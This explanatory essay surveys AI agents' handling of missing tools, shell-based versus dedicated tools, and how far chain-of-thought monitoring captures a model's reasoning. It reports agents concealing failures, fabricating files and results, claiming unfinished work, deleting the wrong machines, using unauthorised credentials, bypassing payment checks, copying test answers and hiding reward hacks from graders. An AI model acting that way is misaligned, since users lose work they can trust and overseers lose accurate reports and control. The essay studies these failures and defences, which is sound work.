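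OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions. For the next model, OpenAI set tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded the model for honestly admitting it. In some of these tasks, the company had disabled the tools or made them return errors. It then compared the two models on similar problems:

| Test | Deceptive responses, o3 (%) | Deceptive responses, gpt-5-thinking (%) |
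|---|---|---|
| Web browsing with broken tools | 61 | 11 |
| Questions about an image that isn't there | 87 | 9 |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47 | 17 |

Training can clearly reduce false claims in situations like those it covers. Evidence from outside OpenAI suggests that the improvement doesn't extend to every similar situation. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks in which a tool was broken or missing or a file was not what the user thought. They counted how often an agent kept the problem to itself:

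| Obstacle | What the agent concealed | Average of 11 models (%) | GPT-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading the file are broken | It couldn't read the file | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| The file lacks the information | The information wasn't there | 76.4 | 75.0 |
| The file is unreadable, but one with a similar name isn't | It used the other file | 53.6 | 42.5 |
| There is no tool for downloading the file | The download failed | 72.0 | 72.5 |
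| There is no such tool, and the file doesn't exist either | The download failed | 60.7 | 0.0 |

GPT-5 was perfect in the last row, where the requested file doesn't exist, and about average in the row above, which differs only in that the file does exist. It seems to have learned to report that a file can't be found, but not that it has no way to download one.

Some agents wrote the missing file themselves, saved it under the requested name and analysed it as though they had downloaded it. On average, this happened in 22% of the tasks in the fourth row and 45% of those in the fifth. Guo and colleagues did not count a fabricated file if the agent gave any hint that it was synthetic, so the total number of invented files was higher. GPT-5 often wrote such files and labelled them as synthetic.

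Guo and colleagues call this deception, but their definition requires only that the final report make the task look more successful than the log does, not that the agent intend to mislead. In some cases the agent at least had the relevant facts, since the log contains a line such as "Dose found: None" shortly before the agent reports a specific dose of a medicine.

The concealment is partly due to the form of the request. Many tasks required the agent to choose one option from a list or answer in a fixed data format, which left no obvious place to report a problem. When the researchers dropped this requirement for three of the models, the share of unreported failures fell from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. Developers often impose fixed formats to make software more reliable, but doing so may remove the agent's only way to report a missing tool.

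Later models still sometimes do this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes tests with unreliable tools in which GPT-5.6 Sol writes in its reasoning that the tools are unavailable, and sometimes plans to disclose this, but then presents unverified work as finished. Someone who monitors only the reasoning would miss the false report. GPT-5.5 more often wrote in its reasoning that it would answer as though the changes had gone through, which made the false report easier to catch. OpenAI estimated from past ChatGPT conversations that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresents how much work it has completed about 30% less often than GPT-5.5.

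### When the agent finds another way

An agent that lacks a tool may look for another route, which is often what the user wants. If a currency converter is missing but the exchange rate is in the conversation, the model can do the multiplication itself. Looking for another route becomes a problem when somebody has withheld the tool on purpose, or when the user hasn't authorised that route. The agent may not be able to tell whether it merely lacks a tool or is forbidden to do the task, because both can produce the same error message.

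OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, when working as a coding agent, goes beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. In one internal case, a user had authorised it to delete three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them under the names given, so it ran its clean-up on three others without asking. In another, a job couldn't read its files, so the model used login credentials without the user's authorisation. OpenAI attributes such behaviour to a mix of eagerness to finish and a permissive reading of instructions, which treats anything not clearly ruled out as allowed.

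On October 9, 2026, Anthropic similarly reported that during evaluations and internal use, its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction when they should have stopped. These reports are mainly about permission. More tools would remove some occasions for this behaviour, but wouldn't teach a model to recognise a prohibition.

Sometimes the missing tool is a safeguard, and an agent that works around every missing tool will work around that one too. In Liu and colleagues' simulated environments, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 noted that a tool for verifying a payment was missing and then transferred $500 anyway. In another task, Claude Opus 4.7 used an alternative tool to bypass a required check.

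### Which response should count as correct?

Researchers disagree about what an agent should do when a tool is missing, and their scoring choices affect the results. Suppose the removed tool calculates the area of a triangle, and the agent still finds the correct area. Cheng and colleagues count this as a failure because the agent should have stopped. It would pass on the Berkeley irrelevance questions because the agent made no call. Guo and colleagues would treat it as honest if the agent said where the answer came from. In SimpleToolHalluBench, a direct answer and an attempt to build a substitute tool both count as hallucinations, though the reviewers tried to exclude questions that a model could answer unaided.

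The strict rule makes sense for the questions in SimpleToolHalluBench. Nobody can work out a building's current occupancy by thinking about it, so a direct answer is a fabrication. The rule makes less sense for the tasks of Cheng and colleagues. Two annotators confirmed that about 95% of a sample were impossible, but they considered only whether one of the remaining tools could replace the missing one, not whether a model could do the task without a tool.

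Some of the "wrong" continuations may therefore have been reasonable, but it's unclear from the published counts how many. The paper lists 223 impossible tasks that GPT-5.5 supposedly completed correctly, which is also the total number on which it continued. The two numbers match for the other eight models too, so the list apparently includes every continuation, whether or not the answer was right. The researchers examined 100 of these cases by hand, and in 91 the model had answered directly without calling any of the required tools. They suspect that the models had memorised answers from public benchmarks, which is plausible, but for simple calculations a model may have worked out the answer itself.

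The opposite error is to accept any response that contains no tool call. A model that makes up a weather forecast in prose then passes, as does one that admits it can't check the weather. Liu and colleagues avoid this by requiring an explicit refusal or a request for clarification. An agent that halts without explanation also fails, since the user can't tell what went wrong. Across all eight categories, agents halted this way in 17.8% of the runs in which they should have held back.

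Guo and colleagues' approach seems the most useful for everyday work, because it lets an agent use a substitute as long as it discloses the substitution. But the substitute must also be good enough for the purpose. A doctor can't use an invented dose of medicine, even if the agent admits inventing it. Nor can disclosure afterwards excuse an action that the user never authorised. In 2.6% of the runs in which they should have held back, Liu and colleagues' agents took the critical action and then claimed they hadn't.

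### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is an instruction, but its effect varies a lot, and neither study discussed here eliminated the problem with one. Yin and colleagues told their most heavily affected model not to use any tool it hadn't explicitly been given. Its hallucination rate fell only from 90.2% to 87.5% when it had no tools, and from 100% to 98.9% when it had only an irrelevant one. Guo and colleagues had more success when they told three larger models not to guess or simulate, and to report any problem. The share of failures that the models concealed fell from 63.8% to 25.0%, from 83.3% to 50.0% and from 77.5% to 30.0%. It may have helped that their instruction included what to do about a failure as well as what to avoid, but the models were also much more capable.

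Preference training works better but can make the model less useful. It trains a model to favour one response in each pair it is shown. In some of the pairs Yin and colleagues used, the better response admitted that a tool was missing. In others, the better response used an available tool and the worse one refused needlessly. The hallucination rate fell from 90.2% to 55.8% when the model had no tools and from 100% to 71.4% when it had an irrelevant tool, but its score on the tool-use task also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34. That drop erased nearly half of the gain from the earlier training, and the model still hallucinated more than it had at the start.

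The paper concludes that reducing hallucination "unavoidably" makes an agent less useful, which is too strong a conclusion from one 7-billion-parameter model. A large model can evidently avoid this trade-off, even if a small one can't. In 96.7% of pairs in the missing-tool category of *AgentAbstain*, Gemini 3.1 Pro both completed the task when it had the tool and held back when it didn't.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method for training a model to report afterwards when it has broken instructions or taken an unintended shortcut. This would not supply the missing tool, but the user would learn about the workaround.

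Another option is to split the job between two models. Cheng and colleagues had a planner list the necessary steps before an executor made any calls, so that a missing tool could be spotted early. The best pair wrongly continued on only 2.6% of the impossible tasks. Judging the planner also requires knowing how many feasible tasks it rejects, because a planner that rejected every task would score 0%.

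Developers can also block invented calls without changing the model. Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, describes a check that runs before each call. It rejects the call if the tool's name is not in the registry, if an argument is undeclared or missing, or if a value has the wrong type. For example, it rejects a call to "wipe_disk" when only "delete_file" exists, and it rejects a money transfer whose amount is "lots". It has to run before any permission check, because a program can't look up the risk level of a tool that doesn't exist. It needs no training and, if the registry is correct, never rejects a properly formed call.

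Many model providers already restrict a model's tool calls to the listed tools and their formats. Iyer tested ten models with prompts designed to provoke errors. When the models wrote their calls as free text, they invented 34 tools. With the restriction, only the two weakest models invented any, 3 in total. Claude Opus 4.8 invented no tools in either case, but it gave arguments of the wrong type in 13% of the free-text tests.

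Calling an invented tool usually just produces an error, because no code exists for it. A call that looks valid is a more serious risk. If a model confuses two tools that take the same kinds of argument, checks of names and formats can't detect the mistake. When several suppliers' tools share one registry, two tools can also have the same name, and the program may run the wrong one.

Errors of this kind don't always prevent success. *StateMirror* (2026) examined 4,398 runs of coding agents and found at least one hallucinated tool call in 43.9% of all runs and in 32.3% of the runs that solved the problem. Its definition of a hallucinated call is broader, and includes calls based on false assumptions about the agent's surroundings, such as what the project contains. Many agents evidently recovered from the mistake, and a developer who checked only whether the problem was solved would not have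 noticed it.

When the check rejects a call, the agent receives an error and faces the original choice again. The agents in Guo and colleagues' study often responded to such errors by making something up. The check also can't catch a result invented in prose, because there is no call to reject. To catch o3's false claim that it ran code on a laptop, a program would have to compare the final answer with the log and flag any mention of running code that has no matching call.

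## Does a general-purpose tool close the gap?

A designer who keeps discovering missing tools may stop adding them one at a time and give the agent a single tool that can run any program. This is usually a shell, a text interface for entering commands, or an interpreter for a language such as Python. With Anthropic's *Bash tool*, for example, files created by one command remain available to the next, so the agent can write a program, run it and fix it.

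An agent with a general-purpose tool can perform any computable operation, within limits on time and memory. Nobody has to foresee that a task will need sorting, because the agent can write a sorting program. *How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash* describes removing every tool from an agent except a shell and a media viewer, and reports that the agent completed about as many tasks as before.

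The gaps that remain have little to do with computation. A program can't read a database without a password, lift a parcel, or know that a customer rang last week with a new address. Some systems also don't offer every operation to programs. ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage IT support, lets an administrator act temporarily as another user. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) included ten tasks that needed this feature. Agents with a shell failed all ten with all four models tested. They found what looked like the right web address and got a reply indicating success, but nothing changed because the feature depends on the browser's cookies. Agents with a browser needed two clicks and succeeded 95% of the time.

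A shell also makes many previously inexpressible operations possible without settling which component should do them. A reader who sees "merge_customers" in a list of tools knows that the agent can merge customers, but "bash" could be used for almost anything. The catch-all "extract-answer" module had the same drawback.

### Merging two customer records

Suppose a shop has two records for one customer, and an agent has to combine them. Record 1041 has three orders and the current phone number. Record 2207 has two orders, an old phone number and a request not to receive marketing.

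One agent has a merge tool that takes the two record numbers. The tool checks that neither record has changed since the agent read it, asks an employee to confirm, moves the orders, and keeps a marketing opt-out if either record has one. If any step fails, it undoes the others. Another agent has only a shell and a database password. It writes a script that moves the two orders to record 1041 and deletes record 2207.

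The script leaves one record with five orders and the right phone number, which would pass most tests. But the customer will start receiving marketing again, because the script deleted the record that held their refusal of it. The merge tool included a step that kept the refusal, and with only a shell, nobody has assigned that step to anything.

| | Merge tool | Shell |
|---|---|---|
| What the log shows | A merge, the two record numbers and who approved it | A script that someone has to read to find out that it was a merge |
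| What someone can permit or refuse | Merging, separately from editing or deleting | Each command, or everything the password allows |
| What can go wrong | Merging two different people, or meeting a case the tool doesn't cover | Merging two different people, losing the refusal, overwriting a recent change, or stopping halfway |

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) makes the same point about software for agents in general. A shell gives the surrounding program only a line of text, whatever the action, while a dedicated tool gives it named arguments that the program can check, log or hold for approval. The article therefore suggests dedicated tools for actions that are hard to reverse.

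The database can also enforce some limits, such as letting an account edit customer records but not delete them. That doesn't help much here, because this merge requires both editing and deleting, and an account that can delete record 2207 can probably delete other customer records too.

The merge tool may not be able to handle a customer who has three records or wants to keep both phone numbers, whereas the agent with the shell can write a different script.

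### How shells compare with specialised tools

In most of the recent tests, agents with a shell complete more tasks than agents with ready-made tools. Bechard and colleagues at ServiceNow compared the two kinds of agent on 729 tasks across three business platforms, using public sets of 7 to 83 tools. One agent with such a set was asked to order an iPad. It found the product but had no tool for ordering, so it filed a support ticket, which left the ordering to a person.

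| What the agent could use | All 729 tasks (%), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | The 444 tasks the tools could in principle do (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made tools | 32.9 and 39.2 | 51.6 and 60.0 |
| Shell | 72.7 and 78.7 | 72.7 and 78.8 |
| One tool that sends any request to the platform | 73.5 and 79.2 | n/a |

By a rough calculation from these figures, two thirds of the gap between ready-made tools and the shell comes from tasks that had no suitable tool. The rest comes from tasks that had a tool, but often one that was too narrow. For example, a tool for reporting an incident might accept only a handful of fields when the platform has dozens.

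The agent in the last row closed the gap without a shell. It could not run programs or save files, but it could send the platform any request, and it did as well as the agent with the shell at a fraction of the cost. The ready-made tools also did best on the platform that had only seven of them, because those seven were general tools that could create, read and update any kind of record.

In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) tested more combinations. They used 174 tasks at a simulated software company, with 60 tools they wrote themselves, and 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law, with 20 tools. The scores include partial credit.

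| What the agent could use | Simulated company (%), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | Banking, consulting and law (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised tools | 44.9 and 45.3 | 41.1 and 39.8 |
| Programs that can only call those tools | 52.9 and 45.1 | 40.1 and 37.8 |
| Shell | 69.4 and 67.1 | 48.5 and 44.6 |
| Shell and specialised tools | 67.2 and 66.3 | 47.2 and 45.5 |
| Shell and tools the agent wrote earlier | 67.1 and 66.4 | 46.9 and 45.9 |

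The agents in the second row could write programs that looped and combined tools, but those programs could do only what was on the list. In most cases these agents did no better than agents that called the tools one by one, so the shell's advantage seems to come mainly from what its programs can reach. The set-up may explain part of the difference, though, since about a third of the restricted programs reported errors on the company tasks. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compares calling the same functions through code and calling them directly. Code was at least as good for 11 of 14 models.

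Earlier results were more mixed. *MCPWorld* (2025) found that the success rate of agents with application-specific tools fell from 53.2% to 43.0% when they lost access to the shell. But in *TheMCPCompany* (2025), which adapted tasks from the simulated company that Mak and colleagues also used, agents given exactly the right tools for each task beat a code-writing agent by 13.8 points and cost about half as much. That code-writing agent used a text-based browser, while the shell agents of Mak and colleagues often sent requests straight to the company's services, which may explain much of the reversal. The agents given the right tools also had no irrelevant ones to sort through.

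A shell can also be the wrong tool for a job it is able to do. In *Testing if "bash is all you need"*, Goyal (2026) asked agents questions about a large collection of software bug reports. An agent that queried a database got 100% right, while one that used a shell to search the same data as files got 52.7% and cost more than six times as much. Some of the shell agent's commands timed out on a collection of 68,000 files. The gap narrowed after the developers fixed the shell software and corrected several of the test's reference answers. An agent with both tools was the most reliable, because it checked its database results against the files.

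Together, these studies are good evidence that a general tool beats a typical ready-made set, but much weaker evidence against a well-designed set that covers the work. They also mostly measure whether the requested result exists at the end, and provide little information about what else the agent did on the way. Bechard and colleagues searched their logs for unrequested changes on tasks that only called for information, and found them in 9 of 465 runs with a shell and 2 of 466 with ready-made tools. Both rates are low, but most of the tasks were simple. In one case, an agent created two records when the user had asked for one, and the test still counted it as a success.

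### A tool for thinking

Anthropic's *The "think" tool* (March 2025) describes a tool that is almost the opposite of a shell. It gives the model a place to reason between other calls, for example to check a customer's request against company policy, but it doesn't fetch information or change anything.

Anthropic tested its "think" tool with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on simulated customer service. For an airline, the tool and a prompt with examples of how to reason raised the success rate from 37.0% to 57.0%. For a shop with simpler rules, the tool alone raised it from 78.3% to 81.2%. On a set of programming tasks, the average gain was 1.6%.

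The model could already reason, so the tool only gave that unassigned operation a place of its own. It is hard to tell from the airline result how much this helped, because the tool did better with examples than alone, and the comparison didn't include the examples without the tool. In December 2025, less than a year after introducing the tool, Anthropic added a note recommending the model's built-in extended thinking instead in most cases, because that feature had improved.

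### Tools that agents write for themselves

An agent with a shell can also save a program and reuse it, so its list of tools grows as it works. Voyager, a 2023 system that played Minecraft, kept a collection of programs this way. Typically, when its tools don't cover a task, the agent writes a function with a name and description, tries it on the task or on tests of its own, and stores it in a folder or registry that it can search during later tasks.

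The weak point is testing. Unlike the abbreviations that library learning produces, an agent's new tool is a guess at a general method, often based on a single example. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, write tools for jobs such as decoding unfamiliar data formats. Some versions of the agent saved the first attempt, while others diagnosed and rewrote it or decided separately whether a tool was needed. The researchers then ran all 222 saved tools on inputs the agent had never seen, and 215 of the tools got every input wrong, although human-written programs passed all the tests.

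This did not show in the agents' task scores. They completed 31% to 34% of the tasks that could be checked, about the same as an agent that wrote no tools. A task needs only one correct output, so a tool that works on one example can pass. A tool with an ordinary bug usually still gives correct answers for some inputs, so nearly every tool may have scored zero partly because the tools returned answers in a different form from the one the tests expected. A later task that relied on such a tool would still run into the same mismatch.

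Stronger models write better tools, but the tools don't necessarily improve results. Across experiments by Mak and colleagues, agents made 75 tools and used 42 of them in later tasks, with no detectable effect on scores. In *CUAWright* (2026), agents working on desktop tasks saved 776 program files and ran about a quarter of them more than once.

Notes seem to be more useful than programs. Bechard and colleagues let an agent keep a folder of notes on what it learned while working through each platform's tasks. The success rate rose by 1.6 to 5.3 percentage points, and on ServiceNow the cost per task fell by 44%. The notes mostly recorded pitfalls, such as a setting that did the reverse of what its name implied. The agent couldn't have computed these and had to discover them by trial and error. The experiment used one model and one order of tasks, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

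*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) found the reverse when agents wrote their own instructions before attempting a task. Success fell by 8.1 to 11.5 points compared with no instructions, whereas instructions written by people raised it by 18.2 to 24.8 points with the same models. The agents sometimes never opened what they had written, or followed confident instructions that were wrong. As *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out, these agents wrote for a task they had already seen and used the result at once, so the test didn't measure reuse. *FinSkillBench* (2026) got similarly poor results on financial tasks and suggests that such instructions may still help if agents can keep, test and correct them over time.

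Agents don't always use a library's operations, even when the library is good. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents write code libraries, then gave the libraries to other agents to build programs with. On a measure combining correctness and simplicity, programs scored about 34 with no library, 46.6 with a human-written one and 48.9 with the best agent-written ones. But the agents using the libraries often rewrote functions that were already there. In a sample of needlessly long programs, reviewers blamed missing functions in only 14% of cases and rigid or awkward ones in 64%. Separately, in *Building to the Test* (2026), coding agents reported finishing a library that their code did not contain.

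### Is the code a good enough record?

People who favour shells argue that code is already a readable record of what an agent did. In *Tools*, Ronacher (2025) describes using a language model to convert a whole blog to a new format. He had the model write a conversion script instead of rewriting the posts itself, so he could inspect the script, run it again on every post and compare the old and new pages automatically. With code, he writes, "you can review the formula, not the calculated result". This is an advantage over having the model convert the posts directly, which leaves only the result to review.

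It is less of an advantage over a merge tool, because someone can review that tool's code once, while a shell agent may write a new script for every merge. In the banking, consulting and law tasks of Mak and colleagues, a typical agent ran seven or eight shell commands per task, with a median of 12 lines each, so a reviewer would have to read about 90 lines per task. When agents saved their own tools, the median fell to 5 lines, but part of the work had moved into files that the command names without showing their code.

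Defenders also argue that narrow tools age badly, and the "think" tool is one example. Anthropic describes another, a feature it built to clear an agent's working memory because one model tended to finish too early as it ran out of space. The next model didn't do this, so the feature became unnecessary. But that argument applies to tools that make up for a model's weaknesses. The rule about marketing refusals exists because of what the customer asked for, so a better model doesn't make it obsolete.

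Critics worry most about losing control over individual operations. While developing their tests, Mak and colleagues found that agents with a shell sometimes copied answers from the public scoring scripts, or read the files behind the simulated coworkers instead of asking them. The shell let the agents look up answers even though no one had given them a tool for that purpose. The researchers had to block both routes before the final runs.

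Narrow tools don't fully prevent this either. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, Bechard and colleagues' agents with ready-made tools used one of them to create a script that ran on the server, and so reached data that none of the tools was meant to provide. They could do this because the account behind the tools had permission to run code. The researchers conclude that the account's permissions matter more than the list of tools, and that approving shell commands by name is a weak safeguard because one permitted command can send any request to the platform. They didn't test agents that were under attack or trying to get around the limits.

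Developers are trying to restore some review without giving up the shell. In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks the user before running most shell commands, but not the read-only commands on a built-in list. In its automatic mode, a classifier makes most of these decisions. This assigns the review to the classifier, but it has to infer from a command's text what a call to a merge tool would make explicit.

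In tests by Mak and colleagues, adding specialised tools to a shell had no detectable effect on scores, although it usually increased the amount of text used. For the shop, the best arrangement is probably to let the agent explore and analyse the data through a shell with a read-only account, and to make the merge tool the only way to change customer records. If the shell's account can also edit the records, the agent can merge them without the tool and skip its checks.

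## How much reasoning can happen outside the steps that are graded?

An agent's log lists every command it ran, but it includes the reasons for those commands only if the model wrote them down. Leading models now usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Process supervision means judging or rewarding the steps of a solution, not only its final answer. It treats the written steps as the full breakdown of the work, so any operation the model performs without writing it down is not graded.

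### How a step gets its score

A process reward model is a network that grades the steps of a solution. To train one, designers cut sample solutions into steps, usually at line breaks, and label each step as correct or not. The network learns to predict each label from the problem and the solution so far. It can then estimate the probability that each step of a new solution is correct. Designers often score the whole solution by multiplying these probabilities.

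In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made the first careful comparison of rewarding only the final answer with rewarding the reasoning steps, using school maths problems. Rewarding only the final answer produced about as many right answers and needed fewer labels. But some right answers came from faulty reasoning, and reducing these cases required feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated that feedback. Their best system made reasoning errors in 3.4% of its solutions with the right answer, down from 14.0% in earlier work.

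In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to competition problems. For each test problem, a model wrote 1,860 solutions and a reward model picked one. A reward model trained on steps picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for one trained on final answers. Choosing the most common answer was correct 69.6% of the time.

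Human labels are expensive, so later researchers automated the labeling. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) has a model finish the solution several times from each step and labels the step by how often it reaches the right answer. That measures whether a step is a good place to continue from, not whether it is justified.

Step grading has since become less central to training. In its January 2025 report on the reasoning model R1, DeepSeek listed process reward models among its failed attempts, because steps are hard to define and to label automatically, and a model in training can easily exploit the reward model. DeepSeek instead rewarded R1 mainly for correct final answers. Graders still help rank candidate solutions and check written proofs, but some developers now avoid grading the chain of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company is fairly confident that grading put no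 significant direct pressure on that model's reasoning text.

Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the model's written thoughts affected its reward. Over the run, the share of reward hacks (ways of earning the reward without doing the task as intended) that went unmentioned in the text rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and signs of hacking in the solutions became more common. In a comparable run where the thoughts were hidden from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is one small experiment, but it suggests that grading the steps can change what a model writes without improving its behavior.

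### A proof that passes with a piece missing

Even an honest grader with good labels can pass a solution that skips something. Suppose the problem is to find every prime number p for which p² + 2 is also prime, and a model writes:

1. If p = 3, then p² + 2 = 11, which is prime.
2. If p is any other prime, then p² + 2 is a multiple of 3.
3. It is also larger than 3, so it is not prime.
4. Therefore p = 3 is the only solution.

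All four steps are true, but the second needs an argument. A prime other than 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, so it has the form 3k + 1 or 3k + 2, and there are two cases to check:

(3k + 1)² + 2 = 9k² + 6k + 3

(3k + 2)² + 2 = 9k² + 12k + 6

Both results are multiples of 3. Step 2 depends on this case analysis but doesn't show it. A grader that checks whether each step is true will pass the solution. A grader that uses labels like those in *Math-Shepherd* will also pass it, because nearly every continuation from step 2 reaches the right answer.

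Multiplying the probabilities can even favour the solution with the gap. Say the grader gives its four steps 0.99, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, for a score of 0.93. A second solution includes both cases as extra steps, each scored 0.98. Even if the grader then gives the step they support a 1, the longer solution scores only 0.92. Scoring a solution by its weakest step would avoid this penalty.

The text of step 2 also doesn't show how the model reached it. The model may have worked through the two cases, recalled the result, or extrapolated from p = 2, 5, 7 and 11, which give 6, 27, 51 and 123, all multiples of 3. Extrapolation happens to work here, but it fails for n² + n + 41, which is prime for every n from 0 to 39 and equals 41 × 41 when n is 40. If a model writes that this formula always gives a prime, a grader that takes the same shortcut will agree. To catch the error, the grader has to do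 the missing work itself, and a score alone doesn't show whether it did.

### Where the unwritten work happens

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It produces each token by running a fixed stack of layers once, which is called a forward pass. The arithmetic behind step 2 can all happen inside that pass. Each layer can use what the layers below it computed, both for the current token and for earlier ones, but the top layer's output can get back to the bottom only through the token the model writes. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to go through text at some point. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) rely on this argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, where they propose reading models' reasoning as a safety measure.

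To answer how long a chain must be, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) treats the model as a circuit of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, with at most two inputs each. Operations that don't depend on one another can run at the same time, so the circuit's depth is the number of operations on its longest path. Multiplying eight numbers by weights and adding the results takes 15 operations but has a depth of only 4, because the eight multiplications happen together and three rounds of adding in pairs then produce the total.

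Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of computation a model can do without passing through readable text. To define it exactly, mark some points in the computation as interpretable, including the input and every written token. For each such point u, let f_u be the function that computes it from earlier interpretable points. Then

opaque serial depth = the maximum over u of [the minimum depth of any circuit that computes f_u]

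The circuit's size may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters in the model. Without that limit, a huge lookup table would count as a shallow circuit for almost anything.

Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable, so the published depths are upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a bound of 4,490 for the smallest version they analyse, which has 1 billion parameters, and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version, so the bound grows much more slowly than model size.

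### A formula for the depth

The definition depends heavily on what counts as readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a standard that someone can apply before training starts. Roughly, a point counts if the model outputs text there, if it first learned to produce that text by imitating human-understandable material, and if nobody has since added tokens without human meanings or turned the text into a code for something else. Their organisation, Redwood Research, gives an approximation for a standard model:

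layers × (4⌈log₂ hidden size⌉ + ⌈log₂ sequence length⌉ + 17)

The hidden size is how many numbers represent each token inside the model, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. The logarithms are there because of adding in pairs, as 8,192 numbers take 13 rounds. With 64 layers, a hidden size of 8,192 and 131,072 tokens, the depth is 64 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,504. The table shows how it changes with the design:

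| Design | Approximate depth |
|---|---|
| As above | 5,504 |
| Twice the sequence length | 5,568 |
| Twice the hidden size | 5,760 |
| Twice the layers | 11,008 |
| The same 64 layers, run four times before each token | 22,016 |
| 1,000 steps of reasoning in hidden numbers | 5,504,000 |

The fifth row is a looped transformer, also called recurrent depth. The last is latent reasoning, in which the model feeds its final hidden numbers back into its first layer without writing anything in between, as in Meta's COCONUT. Neither design needs more parameters, but both remove the points at which the computation had to pass through text. Redwood Research found no open-source model that reasons in text and has a depth above 17,000, and calculates that doubling the depth by looping would equal years of ordinary growth.

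Depths can be compared only if they are defined the same way. For the smallest of those Gemma models, the formula gives a depth of about 2,000, less than half the bound by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, partly because the two definitions allow different basic operations.

### What the number leaves open

The depth limits how many hidden operations can run in sequence, but does little to limit how many can run in parallel. The two cases behind step 2 don't depend on each other, so a model can check them at the same time. Combining the results of a million cases would take only about 20 more rounds. Low depth is therefore weak protection against a skipped case analysis, but much better against a long plan in which each move depends on the one before.

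In the example, each layer accounts for 86 sequential operations, most of which are pairwise additions inside a few weighted sums, so the 5,504 operations are not separate inferences. A trained model is unlikely to get near the bound.

A low figure also doesn't mean that the text is any good. Redwood's measure is designed to stay the same if a model's chain of thought becomes garbled during training, because nobody could predict that from the architecture. It also stays the same if developers train a model to fold several written steps into one forward pass, which shortens the text and leaves more of the work unwritten but doesn't change the depth available for that work. Step 2 is readable, but as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, a readable token is a snapshot of the computation, not an account of it.

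The measure also gives some odd results. Redwood Research attributes DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high depth to a flaw in the definition, which counts the full length of a chain even when its computation is trivial. Some models that pass hidden numbers from token to token, such as Mamba, score only moderately higher than a transformer, because the definition uses the shallowest equivalent circuit and their calculation can also be done in parallel.

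### How much models can do without writing

Evaluators can check the theory directly by forbidding written reasoning, making the model answer at once, and measuring how long people need for problems the model gets right half the time. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated this time at about 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on maths problems, with the figure doubling roughly every nine months.

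The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a similar test of competition maths on two OpenAI models, and OpenAI published the results in the system card for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 3.6 minutes and Astra reached 30.9. At the pace Greenblatt measured earlier, a jump of that size would have taken more than two years. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure, but OpenAI's own tests also found a large increase in what the model can do without a chain of thought. Some of the tasks in those tests required an immediate number, so the model couldn't have moved its reasoning into the answer.

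The cause is disputed. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, relays a report that part of Astra is a looped transformer. A former OpenAI safety researcher said that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Others were less worried about Astra than that competitors would copy the method and take it further. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that models' reasoning might get harder to read anyway, "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Some of his colleagues said the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible.

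OpenAI's later research partly supports him. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models reason better without writing when their base model has lower perplexity (is better at predicting text). draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the same correlation. But the OpenAI study also found that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning. Redwood Research considers the cause of Astra's change unclear, but thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

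If better prediction alone can increase unwritten reasoning, limiting a model's depth can't keep that reasoning at its present level. Open-source models have become only slightly deeper in recent years, and developers have far more room to improve how models use their existing layers than the bound suggests. A depth limit would still rule out the most extreme designs.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

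A model may also write out long reasoning that omits what decided its answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

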